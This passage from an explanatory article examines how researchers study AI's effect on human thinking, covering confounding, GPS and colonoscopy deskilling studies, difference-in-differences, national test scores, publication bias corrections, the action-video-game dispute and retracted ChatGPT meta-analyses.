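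Experiments lasting a few months are possible. The trial at 19 universities lasted a term, and Riva and colleagues describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, however, it was mostly the senior lawyers who benefited, and the juniors showed no average gain. For longer periods, researchers mostly have to observe people who chose whether to use AI, or whose employers chose for them.

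### Comparing people who use AI with people who don't

In a survey of 666 people published in 2025, Gerlich found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Riva and colleagues report that cognitive offloading statistically accounted for this link, and Margondai and colleagues add that the link was strongest among the youngest people.

The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that AI weakened anyone's critical thinking. People who find critical thinking difficult may use AI more (reverse causation), or a third factor may affect both AI use and critical thinking (confounding).

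An invented example shows how a confounder works. Suppose AI has no effect on critical thinking, and half of the population enjoys hard thinking.

| Group | Share who use AI heavily | Average critical-thinking score |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy hard thinking | 30% | 70 |
| Don't enjoy hard thinking | 70% | 60 |

Most heavy users come from the second group, so their average is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 60 = 63. Light users average 67. A survey would find a 4-point gap between heavy and light users even though using AI had no effect.

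Researchers can account for differences in how much people enjoy hard thinking by comparing heavy and light AI users who enjoy it equally. But this only works if they measured enjoyment, and a poor measure removes only part of the gap that comes from enjoyment rather than AI use.

The offloading result doesn't rule out a confounder either. The link between AI use and critical thinking shrank once the analysis took offloading into account, but we would expect the same if people who dislike hard thinking offload more of it, to AI and to everything else. The age difference is also ambiguous, since young people may be more vulnerable or may have had less education.

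Testing the same people repeatedly helps to settle whether chatbot use or the change in cognition came first, but people drop out of long studies. If students whose marks collapse after a year with a chatbot drop out, the remaining users will look unharmed. Similarly, a study that recruits people who have used a chatbot for three years misses anyone who noticed their skills slipping and stopped using it after three months.

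Repeated tests also mix the effects of AI with those of ageing, generational differences and practice at the test. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which nobody improved by retaking a test, but researchers who ignored generational differences would still have found an improvement.

### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

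People have used satellite navigation (GPS) for long enough that researchers can study long-term use. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested the drivers in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In one maze, participants learned which paths led to hidden objects and then saw the paths in new combinations. Those who had learned where the objects were in relation to the landmarks did better than those who had memorised rules such as "go left at the pyramids".

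People with more GPS experience did worse on 5 of 11 measures, including how many landmarks they noticed and how well they drew maps. The correlations were weak, between −0.20 and −0.26. A correlation of −0.20 means that GPS use statistically accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's scores.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures. In one maze, the correlation between GPS use and change in score was −0.68 on the second of two trials (95% interval −0.91 to −0.10), but 0.05 on the first and −0.15 on the two combined, so the result depends heavily on which score is used.

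Dahmani and Bohbot realised that poor navigators might use GPS more to compensate. They argued against this because people who had used GPS for more hours did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. But the ratings were a poor guide to ability. They didn't correlate with any measure in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the second trial. Someone who navigates badly without knowing it could still get lost often and turn on the GPS.

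Dahmani and Bohbot nevertheless conclude that any decline over the three years "can therefore be attributed to" GPS. This is much too strong for a study that followed up only 13 people, had no plan for a follow-up at the outset, and measured GPS use over the same period as the decline. *How is GPS used?* summarises other studies in which people who depended more on GPS reported more anxiety about finding their way. Anxious people have an obvious reason to use GPS, and using it may then leave them with less practice, so the causation could run in both directions.

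### Technology and dementia

The largest body of evidence on older technologies suggests that using them benefits cognition. In 2025, Benge and Scullin pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults. According to Margondai and colleagues, people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Benge and Scullin favour the idea of a "technological reserve" over "digital dementia".

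Reverse causation is a problem here too. Someone in the early stages of dementia may give up email because they keep forgetting the password, and a study would then count them as a non-user who became impaired. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring technology use first and ignoring diagnoses in the next few years, but dementia often develops for a decade or more before diagnosis. Confounding is also likely, since people with more money and education tend to use more technology and have a lower risk of dementia.

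People may start using GPS because they navigate poorly, which makes it look harmful, or stop using computers because their abilities are declining, which makes computers look protective. Either could happen with chatbots. A student who is failing algebra has a good reason to start using one, while a 75-year-old with a failing memory may never learn how. Surveys could therefore make chatbots look harmful to schoolchildren and protective for pensioners, even if they had no effect on either group.

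Margondai and colleagues treat the older-adult studies as a reason to doubt that AI will do harm. This evidence is fairly weak, because the participants had learned to read, write and calculate long before they owned a smartphone, so the studies can't show what happens to someone who never learns a skill. The calculator reviews that Margondai and colleagues also cite are more relevant. These two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. But unlike a calculator, AI can also write the student's explanation.

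### Doctors' unaided detection before and after AI

Researchers can compare the same people before and after AI arrives, instead of comparing users with non-users. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so finding and removing them prevents it.

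After its introduction, the AI was on only some days, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

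#### Other explanations for the fall

The patients changed during the study, as well as the technology. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, part-way through the study, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were younger (median age 59, down from 62), and doctors found adenomas in 15% of people under 60, compared with 36% of older people. There were also more men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, and the fall remained. But they did not know why 37% of the patients were examined, so the later patients may also have differed in other ways.

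The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. That is possible, but the extra examinations partly replaced screening examinations that the study did not count, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

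Chance may have contributed too. The clinic with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. We would expect this if its rate in the first three months had been unusually high.

Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. If the only problem were that doctors had come to rely on a tool that was now switched off, we would expect detection to recover when it was on. The AI may have only partly made up for the doctors' lost vigilance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

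One common objection, reported by Margondai and colleagues, is less convincing. Critics doubt that skill was really lost because other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per examination, did not fall significantly. But that number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the main result. The fall was not significant because the measure was noisier. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, perhaps because they are harder to miss.

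In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination when a machine takes over the searching. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń's team call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for controlled trials.

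#### Other studies of colonoscopy

The most informative comparison comes from a later study in Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, while the Polish team counted those with at least one adenoma, so only changes within each row of the table can be compared.

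| Share of patients with a detection | Before AI | With AI | Later examinations without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The experienced Norwegians did about as well after using AI as before. A fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely given their results, but a fall of 3 or 4 points is still possible. However, AI had not helped them, so they may have paid little attention to it and had no reason to become dependent on it.

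The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept almost none of their gain. Their average in the last phase was still up by about half of that gain, but mostly because doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in that phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination, almost no difference from the first phase remained. These doctors were also about 17 months further into the study by then, so ordinary experience might have made them better and hidden a loss from AI. There was no group without AI to show how much they would have improved anyway.

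The two studies also tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result would be a real but temporary effect on unaided performance.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in detection without AI over three years at one centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. But the patients in the two kinds of room may have differed, even though the researchers had matched them. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it, and in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) the team attribute this gap to unmeasured differences between patients.

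In July 2026, a month after the Norwegian study came out, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported evidence that deskilling was starting to happen in medicine. For colonoscopy, at least, that overstates the evidence, because the fall reported in Poland is disputed and neither the Norwegian team nor Okumura's found one. Okumura's team also point out that studies of deskilling from these AI systems have differed too much in length, patients and methods to allow firm conclusions.

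### Difference-in-differences

The Polish study lacked a group of similar clinics that lost the screening programme at the same time but didn't get AI. With such a group, researchers could have subtracted whatever else changed that winter. Li's team did this with the waiting classes in the university trial, and the method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

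If detection at clinics without AI had fallen from 28% to 24%, the estimated effect of AI at the Polish clinics would be −6 − (−4) = −2 points, a third of the published fall. If it had stayed at 28%, the estimate would remain −6 points.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) provides figures for such a comparison. The US health service for veterans gave AI devices to randomly selected hospitals, and the researchers compared 42 of these with 97 control hospitals. They assigned each control hospital a random date to divide its records into before and after.

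| Patients with an adenoma detected | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that received AI | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| Hospitals without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +4.9 points |

The method assumes that the two groups of hospitals would have changed by the same amount if neither had received AI, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. It can't be checked directly, but records from several earlier periods can show whether the groups used to rise and fall together. If detection at the AI hospitals had already been rising by 2 points a year while the others stayed flat, part of the 4.9 points would not be due to AI. This is less likely here because the hospitals were chosen at random.

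Doctors had the AI when they made these detections, so the 4.9-point gain is in aided performance. Dominitz and colleagues say that the effect on doctors' unaided skill is still unknown. The same hospitals could study this effect by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish clinics did. Researchers would then compare unaided detection on those days with detection at the hospitals that had never had AI.

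### Bans, outages and staggered rollouts

Researchers can also use difference-in-differences when an event outside their control gives some people AI but not others. Such an event is a natural experiment if its timing has little to do with the people it affects.

In a staggered rollout, an organisation introduces AI to different groups at different times, and those still waiting act as the control group. Riva and colleagues describe a rollout to 5,172 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. When the assistant went down, agents kept part of their gain. This is some of the better evidence that people can learn from AI at work, because the agents didn't choose when the assistant would fail and their unaided performance was measured in an ordinary job. But an outage only interrupts the agents' use of the AI, so it can't show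 how they would perform months after losing it permanently.

Researchers can also misread a staggered rollout if they choose the wrong control group. Suppose AI lowers unaided test scores by 2 points each year a school uses it. School A gets AI in 2024 and School B in 2025. During 2025, both schools' scores fall by 2 points, so anyone using School A as the control will conclude that AI had no effect on School B. The right control is a school that does not have AI yet.

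Bans on chatbots are hard to use as evidence. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, but the chatbot was only a few months old and people could get around the block. Bans in individual schools could last longer, but a school may ban chatbots because its exam results have just been unusually bad, and those results would probably improve the next year even without a ban. Researchers would do better to look for schools that lost access for an unrelated reason, such as a dispute with a supplier, and compare supervised exam results.

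### Two weeks without mobile internet

Researchers can create their own outages for feeds and phones. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. A random half started immediately, and the other half used their phones as usual for two weeks first. Everyone took a computer test of sustained attention at the start, after two weeks and after four.

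The first group's attention improved by 0.24 during the block, while the waiting group's did not change. When the waiting group's turn came, its attention improved by 0.28. These figures are the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the differences between groups in the AI experiments.

Two weeks later, with internet access restored, the first group's well-being and mental health were still better than at the start. Castelo and colleagues don't list attention among the benefits that persisted. The two lasting improvements may not be after-effects, because part of the treatment was continuing. People were still using their phones less, at 265 minutes a day compared with 314 before the experiment.

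Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis included people whether or not they kept the block on, but only the 313 who completed all three rounds. Similar shares of both groups dropped out, so dropout probably did not create the effect. But those who dropped out had worse attention at the start, so the result may not apply to the people who find it hardest to concentrate.

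The improvement in attention was also nearly as large for everyone analysed (0.23) as for those who complied (0.26). At most 38% of the people analysed had complied. If the others had gained nothing, the overall figure would have been about 0.10, so they must have improved almost as much. Many of them had probably blocked the internet for a few days, and this may have been enough. But people who had just tried to give up their phones may also have expected to concentrate better and tried harder on the test.

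If the block did improve attention, we still don't know which change was responsible. It removed personalised feeds, but also news, maps and work email, and people spent more time exercising, outdoors and with friends. An experiment on AI-shaped feeds would have to replace the personalised feed with a chronological one and leave the rest of the phone unchanged.

### National test scores

Test results for whole countries seem to avoid many of these difficulties, because they cover people who would never join a study. The best-known international test is PISA, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs every few years. It covers mathematics, reading and science, and 15-year-olds take it in school under supervision, so it measures their unaided performance. Almost all of the 2022 testing took place before ChatGPT's release, so PISA 2025 is the first round in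 which pupils could have been using chatbots for years.

Comparing those rounds can show whether teenagers got better or worse at the test, and whether weak or strong pupils changed more, but not whether AI was the cause. Average mathematics scores in OECD countries had already fallen by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, when schools closed during the pandemic. The pupils who sat the test in 2025 had also lived through the closures, at a younger age. A further fall could be a delayed effect of the closures, and a rise could be a recovery that hides some harm from AI.

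Such changes could easily hide a real effect of AI. Suppose that 30% of pupils use chatbots in a way that lowers their mathematics scores by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as in the Turkish school experiment. The national average would then fall by 0.06 standard deviations. On PISA's scale, where a standard deviation is roughly 100 points, that is about 6 points, less than half of the fall before chatbots arrived.

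Comparisons within a country are more promising than comparisons between countries. If some school districts introduced the same AI tutor a year or two before others, for reasons unrelated to their results, researchers could compare the two groups' scores over several rounds of a national exam. Researchers could also use this method, called difference-in-differences, to compare countries where pupils took up AI quickly with countries where they took it up slowly. But the early adopters are probably richer, with different phone habits and school closures, and there is little reason to think their scores would otherwise have moved in parallel.

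PISA 2025 also provides little evidence about children who grow up with AI, because its 15-year-olds were about 12 when ChatGPT appeared and had already learned to read, write and do long division without it. Children who were six then will turn 15 in about 2031.

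## Publication bias and the pooling of studies

Few experiments on AI and learning are large enough to give a firm answer on their own, so researchers pool them. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Chance errors in both directions then largely cancel out. But if researchers mostly publish the results that chance has pushed upwards, the errors don't cancel, and the average can be too high even when it is precise.

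### How an effect of zero can look like a benefit

Suppose an adaptive game has no effect on thinking, and 40 teams test it independently. Each team gives five different tests to its players and to a control group. Any one test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If the five tests are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%, so about five of the 40 teams will find a benefit. Those five publish it without mentioning their other tests, and the other 35 publish nothing. Another team runs a much larger study and publishes the result whatever it is.

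| Published study | People per group | Standard error | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| B | 25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| C | 32 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| D | 50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| E | 100 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| F | 400 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With n people in each group, it is about √(2/n) when the effect is small. A result is significant if the effect is at least about twice its standard error. Small studies exaggerate the most because they need larger effects to get published. Study A needed an effect of at least 0.62, while study E needed only 0.28.

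If we weight each study by 1/SE², the average effect is 0.17. Psychologists more often use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and here spreads the weight more evenly. It gives 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.62. Nobody invented any data, but the six studies, with 1,254 people in total, now seem to show that the game works.

The average rises further if one team spreads its results over several papers. Suppose team A had found effects of 0.75 on three tests and published each result separately. Anyone who treated these as three independent trials would count eight studies instead of six, and the random-effects average would rise to 0.44.

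### Correcting for results nobody published

A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, the precise studies cluster around the average and the imprecise ones spread evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. In the example, all the small studies lie on the high side. The trim-and-fill method adds imaginary studies on the empty side until the plot is symmetrical, then recalculates the average. In *Overestimation of Action-Game Training Effects*, Hilgard, Sala and colleagues (2019) point out that this method often corrects too little.

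A lopsided funnel can have causes other than publication bias. Small trials may train people for longer or supervise them more closely, and so have larger true effects. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) discusses a mathematical cause. Researchers calculate both d and its standard error by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. If that happens to be too small in one sample, both figures come out too large, so they can be correlated even when every result has been published.

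Regression methods fit a line through the plot:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

Each study has a weight of 1/SE². The slope, b₁, measures how lopsided the funnel is, and Egger's test checks whether it differs from zero. The intercept, b₀, is the predicted effect in a study so large that its standard error is zero. Using the intercept as the corrected estimate is called the precision-effect test, or PET. For the six studies, the line is

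effect = −0.18 + 3.0 × standard error.

The true effect is zero, so PET has overcorrected and made a harmless game look harmful. The five selected results lie close to a line through zero, because each had to be about twice its standard error. Study F was not selected this way, so it lies below that line and tilts it. A related method, PEESE, uses the squared standard error, on the assumption that bias hardly affects large studies. It gives 0.01, which is almost exactly right, but it won't always be this accurate. According to Hilgard and colleagues, PET tends to underestimate real effects, and PEESE tends to find an effect where there is none.

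Selection models use the p-values instead. They estimate the average true effect and how much less likely researchers are to publish a non-significant result than a significant one. If the game's true effect were 0.37 and every team published, we would expect only about two of studies A to E to be significant. The chance of all five being significant would be about 0.6%, so selective publication is a better explanation. The p-uniform method uses only the significant results. If there is no effect, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect produces more values close to zero. In the example, they all lie between about 0.02 and 0.03.

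These two methods assume that publication depends on one main result per study, which poorly describes a trial with nine tests. They also need far more than six studies. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* (2023) warns that most correction methods do badly in some conditions, depending for example on how much the true effects vary between studies. Trying several methods and checking whether they agree is therefore safer. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) does something similar automatically by averaging over many models of bias, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

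Later replications have sometimes supported corrections for publication bias. One meta-analysis found an effect of 0.62 for "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A PET-PEESE correction reduced the estimate to about zero, and Hilgard and colleagues note that a later replication in many laboratories was consistent with the corrected estimate.

### The dispute over action video games

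Bediou, Adams and colleagues (2017), a team that included Green and Bavelier, pooled 22 studies in which young adults played either an action game or another commercial game. The action players improved more, by an average of g = 0.34 (g is d with a small correction for small samples).

The funnel plot was clearly lopsided. Trim and fill added seven imaginary studies and lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.40. Both figures are higher than 0.34 because this analysis first averaged the results within each study. PET and PEESE both gave negative estimates. Bediou and colleagues blamed these on the methods' limitations and concluded that the benefit was real.

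Hilgard's team, which included Simons and Boot, reanalysed the same studies. They couldn't tell which outcome each study had treated as its main one, and there were more than 1.5 billion ways to choose one outcome per study. They applied the selection model and p-uniform to 1,000 of these combinations, chosen at random.

| Method | Effect of action games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
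| Trim and fill | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| Selection model | 0.16 | −0.09 to 0.42 |
| p-uniform | 0.11 | −0.78 to 0.69 |
| PEESE | −0.53 | −0.95 to −0.11 |
| PET | −1.69 | −2.44 to −0.94 |

Bediou and colleagues were right not to believe the PET result, which would mean that a few dozen hours of a shooting game leave people 1.7 standard deviations behind people who played something else. PET can give a negative answer when the true effect is zero, as the six invented studies show, and Hilgard and colleagues say it can go badly wrong when researchers have also left out some of their outcomes. But Bediou and colleagues were wrong to fall back on trim and fill, the method most likely to correct too little. The selection model is more believable, and its interval includes both zero and the original 0.34. Hilgard and colleagues therefore concluded that the benefit was unproven, not that it was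 absent.

Hilgard and colleagues also looked at why studies from Bavelier's laboratory had found an average effect of 0.92, compared with 0.22 elsewhere. Bediou and colleagues had suggested that this was because Bavelier's laboratory trained people for longer. When Hilgard and colleagues accounted for standard errors, the gap between the laboratories shrank from 0.72 to 0.20, which they took as a sign of publication bias. This isn't conclusive, because if the studies with the longest training were also the smallest, and so had the largest standard errors, the adjustment would also remove a real benefit of long training.

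The evidence that the laboratory split trials into several papers is stronger. Three papers from 2006 and 2007 used the same participants without disclosing it. They reported effects of action games on sharpness of vision, on tracking several moving objects and on the useful field of view. Other papers shared some of their participants. Papers from the laboratory reported an average of 1.6 outcomes per experiment, compared with 4 elsewhere. Grouping the papers with overlapping participants raised the laboratory's average to 3.6.

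Bediou's team published a correction in 2018, after seeing a draft of this critique. The correction grouped the overlapping papers, and the average stayed at 0.34. In an early draft of the correction, the team had listed the overlaps and explained that nobody could determine their exact extent anymore, because the laboratory had closed and the surviving records were not detailed enough. The team left that section out of the published version.

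In *Effects of Action Video Game Play on Cognitive Skills* (2023), Bediou, Rodgers and colleagues searched the literature again, used stricter criteria and counted each sample of participants only once. The average effect across 18 samples was 0.30 (0.11 to 0.50). They found no significant publication bias in these experiments, which they thought might be less surprising because the studies were randomised.

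The non-significant test for publication bias in the experiments is weak reassurance. Bediou and colleagues also pooled studies comparing people who already played action games with people who didn't, and there they did find significant bias. The slope of the funnel was 2.10 in those comparisons and 2.12 in the experiments, so the experiments were just as lopsided. Their test wasn't significant because there were far fewer of them. The corrected estimates for the experiments ranged from −0.48 with a regression to 0.33 with a selection model. Randomisation doesn't prevent publication bias, because a team can randomise perfectly and still not publish a disappointing result.

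Smith and Basak (2023), in *A game-factors approach to cognitive benefits from video-game training*, pooled 63 studies of many kinds of game to see which features mattered. Their funnel plot was extremely lopsided, but they found a gain of 0.25 even after a correction similar to PEESE. They concluded that video games "reliably produce transfer to cognition".

But Smith and Basak measured how much each group of players improved between the first test and the last, without subtracting a control group's improvement, so practice at the tests might account for all of the 0.25. They acknowledge that their results are uncontrolled, which makes their confidence hard to understand. They even counted the games that other researchers had used as controls among the games being tested. Those games produced gains 0.32 smaller than the rest. This comparison is more useful, though the absence of unpublished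 results could have inflated that difference too.

Newer work hasn't resolved the dispute. EMJ's *Video Games Linked to Better Cognitive Ability* reports on a 2026 meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues that again found a small positive link, but much of its evidence was correlational. The experiments are compatible with either a modest benefit for attention or no benefit, and averaging the same studies again is unlikely to show which is right.

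### Meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning

Meta-analyses of AI in education have reported much larger effects. In May 2025, Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and found that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.87 standard deviations, enough to put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 81% of the control group. Zhang's *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise* found an effect of 1.19 standard deviations across 52 studies of generative AI. Yeo and Lansford's *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning* (2025) pooled 228 studies of various kinds of AI and found a correlation of 0.53 with cognitive outcomes, equivalent to an effect of about 1.25 standard deviations.

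These figures should have aroused suspicion. In the experiments that took the AI away, the largest gain was about 0.3, and several found losses.

#### A retraction and several corrections

Critiques of Wang and Fan's paper soon followed. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reported numerous mistakes in the numbers Wang and Fan had taken from the original studies, and urged the editors to consider retracting the paper. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* found that correcting for publication bias greatly reduced the effects and left no evidence of a benefit.

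The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. According to Government Technology (2026), the notice mentioned only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* made the paper sound more prestigious than it was, since it had appeared in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a less selective journal from *Nature*'s publisher. Schools and policymakers had almost a year before the retraction to act on the paper's advice to promote ChatGPT in education.

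In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues combined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias. Correcting for it reduced the average effect to 0.20 (0.00 to 0.32), about a third of the uncorrected average. The individual effects varied so much that the result of a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9. A school can therefore learn very little from the average about the product it is thinking of buying.

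Results differ by subject. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, found weak evidence against publication bias and a corrected effect of 0.50. The interval was 0.00 to 0.72, so the benefit could be much smaller. Both this interval and Bartoš's have a lower bound of exactly zero because RoBMA includes models that assume no effect.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found no sign of publication bias in the studies of learning. The average effect on learning was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on which study the researchers left out. They analysed learning separately from productivity, and the meta-analyses that report very large effects may not have separated the two carefully enough.

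#### What the averages measure

Correcting for publication bias doesn't help if the studies measured the wrong thing. In the four-week study by Benítez and colleagues, people using ChatGPT did far better on a crossword but had no clear advantage on tests taken without ChatGPT. A meta-analysis that counted the crossword score as learning would report an enormous benefit. If it averaged five studies of aided work with effect sizes of 1.2 and five unaided tests with effect sizes of −0.2, it would get 0.5, which doesn't describe either aided or unaided performance.

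In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) found this kind of problem in studies from another widely read meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues. The studies often defined the ChatGPT treatment loosely, compared it with poorly matched or barely described control activities, and used outcomes not clearly connected to lasting learning. Weidlich and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT. They add that the pooled effects may be too small as well as too large. This is fair, since a badly chosen control group can hide a benefit.

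*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined comparisons between ChatGPT and other teaching for a related problem. If the class with ChatGPT also gets new exercises or more feedback from the teacher, ChatGPT may not be the cause of its better results. The National Education Policy Center reports that Lawson's team called for higher methodological standards across the field.

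Contractor and Reyes put their own trial in context with a meta-analysis in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, but they warn that such studies are hard to compare for two reasons. Many tested specially designed systems, such as one that gave chess players automatic tips over 12 weeks, and their results are weak evidence about the chatbots students normally use. Others compared AI with a demanding alternative, such as taking notes or an active-learning class, so their results show only how AI compares with that alternative.

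A useful meta-analysis of lasting effects would include only unaided tests and would separate those taken the same day from those taken weeks later. Very few delayed tests are available to pool so far, and the two described earlier, by Contractor and Reyes and by Barcaui, gave results in opposite directions.

### When the alarming results get published

Publication bias can exaggerate harm as easily as benefit. Journalists will be interested in a finding that chatbots weaken the mind, but probably not in a finding that they make no difference. If a team gives students ten tests and publishes only the one on which ChatGPT users did worse, it is making the same mistake as the 40 imaginary teams.

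In the experiments on AI and unaided performance, the two largest losses came from small studies: Shen and Tamkin's, with 52 programmers (−0.74), and Barcaui's, with 85 students tested (−0.68). Liu's second experiment, with nearly 600 people in the analysis, and the Turkish school experiment, with nearly 1,000 students, both found losses of about 0.2. We would expect this pattern if small studies get published only when they find large effects. But it may also have arisen because the programmers were learning something new and Barcaui's ChatGPT users studied for much less time. Publication bias is unlikely to explain all of the harm, since the large experiments also found losses, but −0.2 is probably a better estimate of its size than −0.7.

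AI research might also suffer from publication bias in both directions. If enthusiasts published large gains, critics published large losses, and hardly anyone published small studies that found no difference, the funnel plot would be symmetrical with a gap in the middle. Egger's test would not detect the bias. The average might be about right, but AI's effects would seem to vary far more than they do. This could explain some of the very wide spread that Bartoš and colleagues found, although real differences between products and tests must explain some of it too.

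Luskova and colleagues applied these checks to 291 estimates, from 42 studies, of how much children's learning suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. The uncorrected average was −0.14. A selection model and RoBMA both gave about −0.12, or roughly 30% of a normal year's progress. PEESE gave −0.25, which would mean that the original studies had understated the harm. Luskova and colleagues distrust that figure because of the built-in link between d and its standard error.

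They also ran a deliberately extreme test, throwing out every estimate that showed a significant loss and averaging the rest. The result was 0.02 in the opposite direction, so a severe enough bias could in principle have created the whole effect. But so many results would be hard to hide in this field. Half of the estimates came from samples of 50,000 pupils or more, often from official records, and samples that large can produce a significant result without luck. Studies of chatbots are much closer in size to the studies of action games.

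### Preregistration and registered reports

Preventing this bias is better than correcting for it, so many researchers preregister a plan before they see the data. A useful plan names one main outcome, the time of the test, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the analysis. If each of the 40 imaginary teams had named one main test in advance, we would expect one false benefit instead of five. Anyone pooling the results could also look up the plans and ask the other teams what they had found.

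A preregistration only works if somebody reads it. A team that plans to measure "cognitive performance" can still choose among ten tests afterwards, and a team that registers a precise plan can still report something else. Plans can also leave things out by mistake, as the ACTIVE plan did with the booster sessions. A departure from the plan isn't necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about it to judge whether the results influenced it. Registering a plan also doesn't oblige a team to publish the study.

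Registered reports deal with that last problem. Researchers send a journal their plan before they collect the data, so they can still change it in response to reviewers' criticism. The journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the team follows the plan. Since a null result will be published too, the team has much less reason to search for a significant one.

The 2023 meta-analysis by Bediou and colleagues was a registered report, and it shows the format's strengths and limits. The team replaced its planned statistical model with one developed after the journal had accepted the plan, but they disclosed the change and also published the results of the original analysis. However, they had written the plan after years of working with the same literature, and most of the effects they pooled had already appeared in their earlier meta-analysis. Registering a plan can't remove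 researchers' knowledge of existing results or recover results that other teams never published.

Neither format improves a poor question. A team could preregister a study of how well students write essays with ChatGPT, follow the plan exactly and publish every result, and still not learn how well those students write without it.

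## Planning a trial that could detect a lasting effect

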